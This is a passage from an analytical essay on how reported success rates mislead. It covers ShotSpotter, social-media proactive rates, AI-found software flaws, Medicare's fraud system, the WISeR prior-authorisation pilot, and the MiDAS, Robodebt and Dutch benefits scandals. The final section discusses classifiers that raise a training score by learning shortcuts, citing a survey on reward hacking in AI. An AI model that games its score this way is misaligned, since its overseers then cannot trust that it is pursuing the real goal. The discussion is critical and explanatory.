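The auditors also checked what officers found when they arrived. Police count an alert as a confirmed shooting if there is evidence such as a weapon, shell casings, video, a victim, a witness or a 911 call. They confirmed 20% of alerts in July 2022, 17% in September 2022, and between 8% and 13% in each month from January to June 2023.

In those last six months the contract score rose above 90% in all five boroughs while the confirmed share fell. Padding would produce this pattern, but there are innocent explanations too. The company said it had moved and replaced sensors in Harlem, and better sensors might pick up more real gunfire that leaves no evidence. The two samples also cover different seasons.

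In June 2023 the police received 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings and classed 47 as unfounded, meaning the noise was something else, such as firecrackers. The other 771 were unconfirmed because officers found no evidence either way. The auditors estimated that officers spent 427 hours on the unfounded and unconfirmed alerts.

The police department replied that an unconfirmed alert is not necessarily false, and that later evidence sometimes confirms a shooting. Clark, the company's chief executive, makes the same argument in *Four Fact-Based Arguments Refuting Bogus and Dishonest Claims About ShotSpotter*. Shooters may pick up their casings, and revolvers do not eject any. Another executive told Smart Cities Dive that police recover more evidence when they return in daylight.

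This objection is sound, and it means that nobody knows the hit rate. For June 2023, it could be anywhere from 13%, if every unconfirmed alert was false, to 95%, if every one was gunfire. The comptroller, Brad Lander, assumed that most of the 771 unconfirmed alerts were false when he spoke of officers "chasing down car backfires and construction noise". The contract formula counts all 771 as successes, along with the 47 alerts that the police had already classed as something other than gunfire.

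A longer record shows that the sampled months were not unusual. Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents criminal defendants and wants the city to stop using the system, obtained the department's log of 75,266 alerts from 2015 to 2024. Police had confirmed 16.57% of them. Alerts rose sharply around July 4 and New Year's Eve while the confirmed share fell, so fireworks probably account for some of the unconfirmed alerts. To narrow the range further, the police would have to record which alerts they later confirm, but the audit found that they don't keep this record.

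The formula has another fault, which the police's objection does not address. It counts an alert as a success whether or not anyone confirms it, but counts a miss only if the police learn of the shooting in some other way. If the sensors miss a gunshot and nobody calls 911, the score stays the same. The company says people report no more than about 20% of gunfire, so there could be many such shootings.

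Figures from a one-year trial in Durham, North Carolina, give an idea of how much this matters. According to Smart Cities Dive, the economist Philip Cook found 1,447 reports of gunfire in the trial area, of which 72%, or about 1,042, included a ShotSpotter alert. Police confirmed 282 gunshots, and for 40% of these, about 113, there was only a 911 call. New York's formula would give

1,042 / (1,042 + 113) = 90%.

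The system would have met New York's target although it had caught only 60% of the confirmed gunshots. (Some of the 113 may have been indoors, and New York's contract would not count those as misses.)

The auditors advised the police not to renew the contract without a fuller evaluation, but the department said there was no time for one. Comptroller Lander sent back the first version of the renewal on procedural grounds, not because of the audit (New York City Comptroller, *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, 2025). Among other flaws, it added an optional fourth year that procurement rules did not allow, and the police had signed it without the required legal approvals. Two weeks later, SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. It called the 90% target an "accuracy rate" and reported a 2024 average of 94%.

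The renewal was due to run until December 2027. In March 2026, Clark told investors on SoundThinking's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026) that the city's budget plans left the agreement "fully intact". The NYPD's current policy on the system, *ShotSpotter* (2026), contains no performance figures.

### The 97% accuracy claim

SoundThinking also advertises 97% accuracy across all its customers, a figure that comes from a different calculation. A spokesperson cited it in response to the New York audit, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

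Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which SoundThinking commissioned, uses SoundThinking's own record of the alerts it sent, which totaled 270,367 in 2022. SoundThinking relies on its police customers to report suspected errors, then reviews each reported incident and decides whether it was an error. This gave an accuracy of 97.63% for 2022, with false alerts making up 0.36% of the total.

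An alert therefore counts as correct unless somebody complains about it. If New York had reported its 47 unfounded alerts from June 2023 and the company had accepted them all, 5% of that month's alerts would have counted as false, and if the police had reported none, the figure would have been zero. In both cases, the 771 unconfirmed alerts would have counted as correct. New York's 5% is more than ten times the national rate of false alerts. The more likely reason is that many police officers don't bother to report false alerts caused by fireworks, though the city may be unusually noisy.

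Edgeworth recognised this problem and tested for it by leaving out the customers that reported the fewest potential errors. In Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), an earlier version of the study by a sister company, this lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. For 2019, leaving out the bottom tenth lowered it from 97.39% to 96.65%. Edgeworth took this as a sign that the result did not depend on how much customers reported.

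That small drop in accuracy means the error rate rose by more than a quarter, from 2.61% to 3.35%. Accuracy also fell in 2020 and 2021, as one would expect if customers that report more also uncover more errors. The test compares customers only with one another, so if nearly all of them ignore unconfirmed alerts, removing those that report least won't reveal it.

A better check would use noises whose cause the tester already knows. On tests for false alerts, SoundThinking's *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system* cites a false-positive rate of 0.5%, which it attributes to Edgeworth, but this rate also depends on customers' reports. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, argues that the company largely skipped the validation tests and error analysis expected of a forensic method. The system may still be very good at recognising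 gunfire, but a lack of complaints is poor evidence of that.

### The proactive rate

Social media companies have published a similar figure, called the proactive rate, for the removal of harmful posts. It is the share of removed posts that the company's software found before any user reported them. The rate leaves out harmful posts that were never removed, so a rate of 97% does not mean that the software catches 97% of harmful posts.

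Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts. The software finds 39 of them, and moderators remove one more after a user reports it.

| | Found by software | Removed after a report | Never removed | Proactive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 39 | 1 | 960 | 97.5% | 4% |
| Moderators ignore reports | 39 | 0 | 961 | 100% | 3.9% |
| Moderators act on more reports | 39 | 200 | 761 | 16% | 24% |

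The software is equally good in every row, but the company's proactive rate is highest when it ignores user reports and lowest when it acts on them.

In 2021 Facebook reported a proactive rate of about 97% for hate speech. That October, the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents in which employees estimated that the company's automated systems removed posts that accounted for only 3–5% of hate speech views. Both figures could be correct, because the 97% is a share of the posts Facebook removed and the 3–5% is a share of all views of hate speech.

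Facebook replied that removals were the wrong measure, because it also made many posts less visible without deleting them. It preferred prevalence, the share of content views that are of hate speech, which it put at about five in 10,000 and falling. Prevalence is a better measure of what users experience, because it includes posts the company failed to remove. But the company has to estimate it from a sample, and its own reviewers decide what counts as hate speech.

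These figures no longer reflect how the company works. In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's owner, announced that its software would concentrate on illegal and severe violations and would usually wait for a user's report before acting on milder ones. That change would lower the proactive rate for milder violations even if the software still recognised them just as well.

### Software flaws found by AI

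In computer security, AI has made flaws much easier to find, so the number found is now a less useful measure of how much safer software has become. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in 2026, uses AI models such as Mythos Preview to look for flaws in widely used software. Anthropic reported scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and which volunteers often maintain.

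Finding a software flaw makes users safer only after several stages. The AI flags a possible flaw, a person checks that it is real, someone reports it to the maintainers, the maintainers write a fix, and users install it. A company can truthfully report the total for any of these stages, much as a fraud programme can choose to report either identified or adjusted savings.

Openwall (2026), a site for security specialists, reproduced figures that Anthropic published in May 2026. Anthropic had "disclosed" 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, and to its knowledge maintainers had patched 97 of them, or 6%. "Disclosed" here means that Anthropic had told the maintainers, though a casual reader might think the flaws were public. A later version of Anthropic's dashboard lists 37,966 candidates, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376, or about 17%.

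VulnCheck, a security company that tracks software flaws, has compared these totals with Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual findings. In its first review, VulnCheck noted that Anthropic claimed 88 published security advisories while the dashboard showed only 27 fixed flaws. Timing may explain part of the gap, because Anthropic publishes details only after a waiting period. Until then, the ledger contains a hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that nobody has rewritten the finding.

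Five months into the project, VulnCheck found that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer and that the ledger listed 202 as fixed. Anthropic's explanation on its dashboard, which VulnCheck quotes, is that independent human review is "the rate limiting step".

That explanation is reasonable, and the low percentage is partly to Anthropic's credit. If the company had cared only about the number of flaws it reported, it could have sent all its candidates to maintainers without checking them. It also lowered three of its totals in November, including the number of flaws reported to maintainers. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many findings were duplicates and that the company had withdrawn others. VulnCheck's criticism still matters for anyone who measures safety by the number of flaws found, because attackers can still use a flaw that nobody has fixed.

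When reports arrive unchecked, maintainers have to check them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, described this burden in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). By July 2025, only about 5% of that year's security reports to curl had turned out to be genuine, and a typical report occupied three or four people for at least half an hour each. At that rate, the team spent 30 or more person-hours for every real flaw. Newer AI models may well produce better reports, but maintainers still have to read them, and a genuine report takes longer to handle than a false one because somebody has to fix the flaw.

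Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws. Fixing the rest is still worthwhile, because nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will choose, and some may go unexploited only because maintainers fixed them in time. But a tool that finds 1,000 obscure flaws may protect fewer people than one that finds a single serious flaw in a program that most websites use.

### Questions to ask about a published rate

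- What would make this figure go down? If false alerts or missed cases would not, it does not measure them.
- How does the calculation treat cases that nobody has checked, and what would the figure be if all of them were failures?
- Which failures are missing from the bottom line of the fraction, and would anyone have noticed them?
- Who reports the errors, and does the organisation being scored decide which reports to accept?
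- At what stage does the count stop? A flaw that someone has found, reported or fixed could each count as one success.
- Has the definition changed since the last figure came out?

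## Paying for results

Governments often fund a detection system out of the money it is supposed to save. The estimate of those savings usually comes from the agency that wants the budget or the contractor that wants the fee. Both have a reason to estimate high, although a high estimate may still be honest.

### Two savings figures for one system

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. In June 2011 the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), introduced the Fraud Prevention System, which searches claims for unusual billing patterns and sends leads to contractors who investigate them. Congress provided $100 million and told the health department's inspector general to check the reported savings for three years.

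The system cost $46.9 million in 2014, its third year. HHS OIG's report on that year, *The Fraud Prevention System Increased Recovery and Prevention of Improper Medicare Payments* (2015), gives more than one figure for what the system saved.

| Savings in 2014 | Amount | Per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by contractors | $586 million | $12.49 |
| Identified savings, as certified | $454.0 million | $9.68 |
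| Adjusted savings, as certified | $133.2 million | $2.84 |
| Part of the adjusted savings that the system itself initiated | $85.8 million | $1.83 |

Identified savings are all the money at stake in actions the system helped bring about, such as demands for repayment. CMS never recovers much of this money, for example because a provider has closed. It therefore multiplies the identified amount by factors based on past results, which reduced it to 29% of its original value in 2014. More than half of the adjusted figure, $75.2 million, is an estimate of what providers would have improperly billed if CMS had not revoked their right to bill.

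Contractors had also credited the system with savings it did nothing to produce. One contractor was already acting against a provider based on its own data when an analyst found a lead from the system about the same provider. The analyst added the lead to the file, and the contractor credited the system with all $981,000. HHS OIG refused to certify savings like these and blamed unclear instructions from CMS, not dishonesty. If a lead had helped at all, HHS OIG certified the whole sum. In one $16 million case, the system had only added two suspects to an existing list, but nobody could determine how much of the money was due to that addition.

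The earlier figures were less impressive. In the first year, CMS reported savings of about $115 million, but the inspector general could not confirm them because the method was too inconsistent. In the second year, identified savings were $210.7 million and adjusted savings were $54.2 million, a return of $1.34 per dollar spent.

CMS nevertheless said it would decide whether to expand the system "based primarily on the identified savings". It argued that adjusted savings mattered mainly for the audit, that recovering money depends on many other processes, and that the system has benefits that are hard to quantify. HHS OIG replied that identified savings are not a true return on investment because Medicare realizes only part of those savings. It said adjusted savings should guide expansion.

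CMS has a point that software can work correctly even when Medicare doesn't recover the money, as when a model flags a fraudulent clinic whose owner has already moved the money abroad. But the decision to expand is about money, and identified savings can favour the wrong models. Suppose one model flags $10 million in claims from shell companies, of which Medicare will recover 5%, and another flags $3 million in claims from hospitals, of which it will recover 90%. The first model has more than three times the identified savings, but Medicare recovers only $0.5 million from its flags, compared with $2.7 million from the second's.

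To make that comparison, CMS would have needed to know how much each model saved. A 2017 inspector general audit found that the system could not trace savings to individual models. CMS could therefore show that the system as a whole paid for itself, but could not tell which models did.

CMS published both figures and explained the difference, so none of this amounts to gaming. By 2026, however, CMS was also using an estimate of averted spending to decide how much to pay some of its contractors. It had previously paid a group of companies called Recovery Auditors based on their results.

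### Recovery Auditors

Recovery Auditors examine claims that Medicare has already paid, looking for overpayments and also for underpayments. They receive a share of the money they correct in either case, rather than a fixed price. Under the first national contracts, that share was 9% to 12.5% for most types of claim. Medicare takes little financial risk because it pays nothing to a company that finds no errors.

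The fee rewards large corrections that take little work. Auditors soon concentrated on short hospital stays, where they could argue that the patient needed treatment but not inpatient admission. Medicare then took back the whole inpatient payment. At a 10% fee, a disputed $10,000 stay was worth $1,000 to the auditor, many times more than a billing error on a blood test.

Hospitals said that the auditors were often wrong and pointed to their own success on appeal. The inspector general's 2013 review of the programme found that providers had appealed only about 6% of the overpayments identified in 2010 and 2011, and that 44% of those appeals succeeded. The successful appeals came to less than 3% of all the overpayments, but providers may have left many wrong findings unchallenged because an appeal would have cost more than the claim. An outside contractor that re-reviewed samples for CMS agreed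 with the auditors more than 90% of the time. Medicare's rules on short stays were unclear enough that two competent reviewers could disagree, so a reversal did not always mean that the auditor had been careless.

By 2014, hundreds of thousands of appeals were waiting for a hearing, many of them over short hospital stays. CMS offered hospitals 68% of the disputed amount if they dropped their short-stay appeals. That was a large concession for an agency that believed its auditors were nearly always right, though clearing the backlog was also useful in itself.

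CMS changed the terms in stages. In the trial that preceded the national programme, an auditor kept its fee if the provider lost the first appeal but won a later one. Under the national contracts, the auditor had to repay the fee after a reversal at any level. Later, CMS delayed the fee until the second level of appeal was over. It also required auditors to be accurate in at least 95% of reviewed cases and to lose fewer than 10% of first-level appeals. If an auditor fell short, CMS could reduce the number of records it was allowed to request.

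That last change probably matters more than repayment. An auditor that repays a fee for a wrong finding loses only what it spent on the work. If it is then allowed to request fewer records, it also loses income from correct findings, so a wrong finding can cost it more than it could have gained.

### How WISeR pays for denials

On 1 January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR). It runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and covers about a dozen kinds of treatment, including nerve stimulators, steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. One technology company in each state uses AI and clinicians to decide whether a treatment meets Medicare's existing coverage rules.

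A doctor can ask for approval before treating a patient, which is called prior authorisation. If the doctor treats the patient without asking, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. The company earns a share of the spending that its refusals prevent, and nothing for approvals. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, Hanson (2026) contrasts this with the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims, which receive the cost of their reviews whatever they decide.

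CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the payment for refusing a prior authorisation request:

payment = *B* × (1 − *d*) × 25% × *q*.

*B* is the regional benchmark, the average amount Medicare paid in that state over the previous 12 months for a visit that included the treatment, after subtracting the patient's share. *d* is a discount for refusals that would have happened anyway, equal to the share of such claims that the regular contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. *q* is a quality multiplier of 100%, 95% or 90%. (EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, gave the company's share in March as up to 20%, but the guide sets it at 25%.)

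Take an implanted nerve stimulator. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), an analysis by a health policy research organisation, puts the average Medicare payment for stimulator services at $17,200 in 2024. In its example of the discount, CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) uses 3%. With those figures and a full quality score, one refusal earns the company

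$17,200 × 0.97 × 0.25 × 1 = $4,171.

Some of this design is careful. The discount stops companies from charging for savings Medicare was already making. CMS also recalculates old claims at current prices, which matters a great deal for skin substitutes, which accounted for 83% of spending on the chosen treatments in 2024. On the day WISeR began, CMS cut their price nationwide, a change it expects to reduce spending on them by nearly 90%. Without the recalculation, the companies would have earned a share of the savings from the price cut.

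But the benchmark is closer to identified than to adjusted savings in one respect, because it does not subtract what Medicare spends on substitutes for the refused treatment. Someone who cannot have an injection may have surgery or take opioids instead. CMS said in its request for applications that it would look for such substitutes when it monitored patients' health, but they do not reduce the payment for the refusal.

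### The safeguards

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several protections against wrongful refusals. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. CMS audits decisions and can demand a corrective plan, withhold payment or end the contract. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The company is paid only once however often it refuses the same request, covers the cost of every further review, and loses the payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds.

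A doctor cannot directly appeal a refused request. Under CMS's guide, the doctor has to provide the treatment, bill Medicare, receive a denial and then appeal. A hospital may take that risk for an injection, but the risk is much greater when it implants a $17,200 device without knowing who will pay for it. In practice, the doctor's main remedy is to resubmit the request to the company that refused it.

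An approved resubmission cancels the payment only if the doctor sends it within 120 days of the first decision. After that, CMS treats it as a new request for payment purposes. If the company refuses a treatment in January and the doctor resubmits the request in June, the company keeps its January fee even if it then approves the treatment. If it refuses again, it can earn a second fee. The phrase "one payment per beneficiary" in the shorter CMS document is therefore true only within each 120-day period.

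The quality penalty is small. CMS scores each company on measures that include accuracy and timeliness. A company that scores 85% or more receives full payment, one that scores 60% to 84% receives 95% of it, and one that scores lower, even zero, receives 90% unless CMS also imposes a sanction. CMS had described the adjustment in its request for applications as "critical" for enforcing quality and minimising adverse incentives, but a deduction of at most 10% may be too small to do that.

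### What one wrongful refusal is worth

Suppose a company is considering a request for a stimulator that clearly meets Medicare's rules. If it approves, it earns nothing. If it refuses, it earns $4,171 unless the doctor challenges the decision in time, by resubmitting or by treating the patient and appealing, and wins. Write *c* for the chance of a challenge and *r* for the chance that a challenge succeeds. The expected payment is then

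$4,171 × (1 − *c* × *r*).

| Chance of a challenge | Half of challenges succeed | 80% succeed | All succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3,962 | $3,837 | $3,754 |
| 50% | $3,128 | $2,503 | $2,086 |
| 90% | $2,294 | $1,168 | $417 |

Every figure is positive because a company that has to return the payment is no worse off, on this part of the calculation, than if it had approved the request. Repayment alone can therefore reduce the reward for a wrongful refusal but can't turn it into a loss. If doctors challenged WISeR's refusals as rarely as providers appealed against Recovery Auditors, and won as often, the expected payment would be $4,061.

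The quality multiplier has a limited effect on this. A company with 1,000 payable refusals loses 5% of its income if its score slips from the top band to the middle one, but it could make that up with 53 more refusals of the same average value. If doctors challenge half of the wrongful refusals and win 80% of those challenges, the company would need 88 wrongful refusals for 53 to stand. It would need 186 to make up for the 10% penalty.

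Two things have the opposite effect, and both could be stronger than the multiplier. One is the cost of the work. Software can approve a request alone, but a clinician has to review a refusal. Suppose an injection costs Medicare $400 and the clinician's time costs the company $60. The payment for a refusal is $97. If a refusal has a 50% chance of being challenged and a challenge has an 80% chance of succeeding, the expected payment is $58, so the company would lose money even before paying for the second review. Pain treatments, which are generally much cheaper than implants, accounted for 86% of the patients in KFF's national figures. The argument that the rules discourage careless refusals may well be right for these patients, but it is much weaker for expensive implants.

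The other is the risk of losing the contract. If a company expects to make $10 million from the rest of the pilot, a wrongful refusal worth $2,503 loses money on average if it raises that risk by more than about one in 4,000. The threat is credible in the sense that other companies want the work, since EFF's list of released records includes applications from 66 companies for the six places. Whether it deters anyone depends on how likely CMS is to notice wrongful refusals and act on them.

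This calculation describes an incentive and does not predict what any company will do. Most clinicians would not knowingly refuse a patient treatment for their employer's profit. The more realistic worry is that people neglect work that nobody pays for, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model. A company that earns money only from refusals has a reason to improve the software that finds grounds for refusing before the software that approves people quickly, even if no one makes a dishonest decision.

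### The first months of WISeR

EFF sued for records about the pilot in March 2026 and published about 1,000 pages in September. The records show that two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more requests than it approved.

Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a Washington Post finding that the contractor in Texas approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician's review. Private Medicare plans often approve more than 90%. The physicians approved more than half of the requests that did not pass at first, which is good evidence that human review changes outcomes. It also suggests that the first stage turned away many requests it should have passed.

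High refusal rates do not prove that the refusals were wrong. CMS chose these treatments because it thought doctors overused them, so refusals should be more common than for an average treatment. Doctors were also new to the paperwork, and a company may refuse a request because of a technical error. The company can still be paid for such a refusal if the request contains the minimum details that CMS needs to calculate a payment. Finding out how many refusals were wrong would require a review of the medical records, and nobody has published one. In a letter that Representative Suzan DelBene's office (2026) released in June, lawmakers complained that CMS had not yet published comprehensive data on the pilot.

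The best-documented problem is delay. Companies are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, reports a survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which procedures that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight weeks. The senator opposes the pilot, and hospitals earn money from the procedures, but CMS's own records also show widespread delays.

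One of the patients in the senator's report was Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman with severe back pain. WISeR's contractor refused his injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the application. While he waited, he was in pain, could not drive and missed an anniversary cruise. Because the reversal came within 120 days, the payment rules would give the company nothing for the refusal. The rule worked as CMS intended, but it did not prevent the delay in his treatment.

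The delays do not fit well with the theory that the payment formula caused the trouble, because a company earns nothing until it answers a request, and slow answers lower its quality score. In Ohio, the contractor Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. Automatic approvals earn nothing, so a company that cared only about its fees would probably not have chosen them. The simpler explanation is that CMS launched the pilot only six months after announcing it and refused to postpone it.

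CMS did notice. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, introduced more than 800 further pages on 27 October, and these include letters from CMS to four of the six companies. Hanson summarises them:

| Company and state | What CMS raised | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
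| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems after a late start, and said clinical review was unaffected |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | No written reply in the release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extension | No written reply in the release |

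Only the letter to Virtix is about the refusals themselves. CMS later required a corrective plan from Virtix, but according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, the reason was missed 72-hour deadlines. CMS told Innovaccer that it would withhold payments if the company missed more deadlines, so the sanctions beyond the quality multiplier are more than a formality.

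*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that officials think the pilot can reduce fraud and contain costs, while some doctors and patients call it "horrendous". The case for the pilot rests on the record of prior authorisation. After CMS required it for a group of outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and Botox injections, Medicare's half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. A study of a similar rule for routine ambulance journeys found no increase in emergencies, hospital stays or deaths. But those programmes did not depend on paying reviewers a share of the savings, so their success supports prior authorisation but not WISeR's way of paying for it.

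On the evidence so far, WISeR's terms can make a wrongful refusal profitable, but no published record shows that a company refused a patient for that reason. Virtix's refusals deserve the closest look because CMS itself questioned them. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal, and the temporary law that funds the pilot expires on 11 December 2026.

### Michigan's penalty fund

WISeR's companies at least have to return the money when they lose. Some governments have gone further and expected a fraud detection system to finance itself, or budgeted for its savings before it had found any fraud.

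In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits they were not entitled to. The software compared what claimants and employers had reported. When an employer reported earnings for a whole quarter, the software could spread them evenly over the weeks, so someone who had worked for one month and been unemployed for two appeared to have hidden income. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the person did not answer within about ten days, the software could make a finding of fraud without an employee reviewing the case.

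The penalty was four times the overpayment, so a person accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 owed $5,000 plus interest, which the agency could take from wages and tax refunds. When the agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that the software had made alone, it reversed about 93% of them. In total, including cases in which staff had played some part, the agency wrongly accused around 40,000 people.

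The penalties went into a fund that the agency could use for its own administration, including anti-fraud work. According to press reports, the balance grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. An agency in that position gains income from every uncontested accusation and loses income when it corrects its mistakes.

The evidence that this caused the harm is circumstantial. Spreading earnings over a quarter and treating a failure to respond as guilt would have produced false accusations even if the penalties had gone elsewhere. No public document shows that officials chose these rules to fill the fund. The fund may help explain why the system ran for almost two years before the agency stopped making fully automated findings, because the fund's accounts would have looked excellent throughout. Bad data and the lack of human review are better-supported causes of the false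 accusations, and the size of the penalty explains much of the damage those accusations did.

### Robodebt's promised savings

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake with annual income. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the second half, when she earns nothing. Dividing A$26,000 by the 26 fortnights in a year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight she was on benefits. From 2016 the government sent such people letters and demanded the money back unless they could prove the calculation wrong, often with old payslips.

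The money went to the national budget, not to the department that ran the scheme, so there was no fund like Michigan's. The pressure came from forecast savings. The 2015 budget counted on more than A$1 billion, and later budgets added to the total. Once a government has announced such savings, a department that raises fewer debts creates a budget shortfall that somebody has to cover.

The evidence here is much firmer, because a royal commission questioned the officials and read their papers. Its 2023 report found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income this way was not consistent with the law. The proposal sent to ministers in 2015 left out this advice. The commission concluded that the head of the department responsible knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent, knowing that the minister wanted it and that the promised savings were impossible without averaging.

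That comes close to the definition of gaming, since officials pursued a savings figure by a method they had reason to think unlawful. It does not make the savings target the only cause. The averaging was wrong in itself, and the scheme also made people disprove debts that the government should have had to prove. But the savings would have disappeared without the averaging, and the commission's findings link the decision to continue it to the wish to preserve the savings.

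The savings did not last either. In 2021 the judge who approved a settlement of the main class action said the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had to refund what it had collected and cancel the rest. The scheme cost over A$500 million more than it saved, according to the royal commission's figures.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

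The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over childcare benefits. If parents could not document a small part of their own contribution to the fees, the authority could make them repay the entire year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. A risk model chose some of the applications for checking, and for years one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

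Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* describes a funding rule, known as the "business case", that required the tax authority's anti-fraud work to bring in at least enough money to cover its cost. The report argues that this gave officials a perverse incentive to reclaim as much as possible. An official who demanded €20,000 from a family over a missing €300 receipt contributed far more to the business case than one who asked for €300.

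The law is enough to explain the size of the demands, though Amnesty's argument is plausible. The authority read the legislation as all or nothing, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until October 2019. Officials would probably have demanded the full amount even if their unit had had a guaranteed budget. The 2020 parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, officials, the judges who upheld the demands, and parliament itself, which had called for tougher action after an earlier fraud scandal.

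The business case may have had more influence on how many families the authority pursued and how slowly it relented. Nobody has been able to separate its effect from that of the political pressure of those years, which would have pushed officials in the same direction. The evidence that it contributed is stronger than in Michigan, because the work was explicitly required to cover its cost, but far weaker than for Robodebt, where investigators could trace a particular decision to the promised savings.

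## Systems trained to raise the score

The software behind Michigan's false fraud findings applied one mistaken rule about earnings to everyone whose records fitted it, and it gained nothing from the penalty fund. In an office, somebody has to decide to bend a rule, and others may refuse, as Sergeant Donegan said she did in Austin. Software trained to raise a score can produce the same result without anyone intending it. It can also try millions of rules where a manager might think of five, so it is more likely to find one that raises the score but harms the goal, and it then applies that rule to every case.

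### From label to threshold

Many detection systems are classifiers, programs that learn from past examples to sort new items into groups such as "fraud" and "honest". An insurer building one from its old claims first needs a label for each claim. Ideally, the label would show whether the claim was fraudulent, but the insurer's files record only whether investigators confirmed fraud.

Thomas and Uminsky describe an example of such a substitution in medicine. Researchers who searched medical records for predictors of stroke found accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies among the best, though none of these makes sense as a risk factor. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, had the right tests and received a billing code for stroke. The model had largely learned to pick out people who use a lot of health care.

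The next step is the loss function, a formula for how badly the model's scores fit the labels. Training adjusts the model to make the loss as small as possible. With a common choice, log loss, a claim with score *s* adds −ln(*s*) if its label is "fraud" and −ln(1 − *s*) if its label is "honest". For a group of similar claims, of which a share *q* have the label "fraud", the average is

loss = −*q* ln(*s*) − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *s*),

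which is smallest when *s* = *q*.

Suppose 40% of the claims from a ring of clinics are fraudulent, but the paperwork is so convincing that investigators confirm fraud in only 5%. The correct score is 40%, but its average loss is 0.53, compared with 0.20 for a score of 5%, so training moves the model towards the wrong answer. The measure has replaced the goal, because the loss formula takes no account of fraud that investigators failed to confirm. Thomas and Uminsky point out that deep learning, by definition, makes a measure the target.

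Finally, the insurer sets the score above which it investigates a claim. Suppose 10% of the claims that resemble clumsy staged collisions are fraudulent and investigators confirmed nearly all of these frauds, so the model gives the group a score of 9%. With a threshold of 8%, the insurer will investigate these claims and pay the clinics' lower-scoring claims without investigation. Lowering the threshold would reduce its hit rate, so 8% would seem to be the right choice. Because of selective labels, next year's training data would contain even fewer confirmed frauds at the clinics.

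Other labels are biased in other ways. A model trained on money recovered partly learns to predict who can repay, and one trained on convictions learns to predict which cases prosecutors used to win. These records may still be the best available, and a model trained on them can do much better than choosing claims at random. But testing the model on more of these records will not reveal what it misses, because the test labels have the same gaps.

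### Shortcuts and flawed tests

A classifier can also learn to recognise something that happens to accompany the label. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of models trained to spot pneumonia on chest scans. The models learned to recognise scans from hospitals with high pneumonia rates, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

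Security researchers have documented this problem unusually well in their own work. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading conferences for ten common errors and found at least three in every paper. In 90% of the papers, the data did not fully represent the real problem. In 73%, the researchers had at least partly trained their systems on information that would not be available in practice, such as details of the test data. Some researchers also tuned a system's settings or alert threshold on the test data, which makes the system look better than it will be in use.

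Arp and colleagues then repeated four kinds of experiment to find out how much such errors matter.

| Task | Shortcut in the data | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Finding malicious Android apps | Harmless apps came from Google Play, malicious ones from Chinese app stores | Recall fell from 96% to 85% when all the apps came from Google Play |
| Finding flaws in source code | Some memory sizes appeared almost only in safe code | A much simpler model caught 96% of flaws, the neural network 82% |
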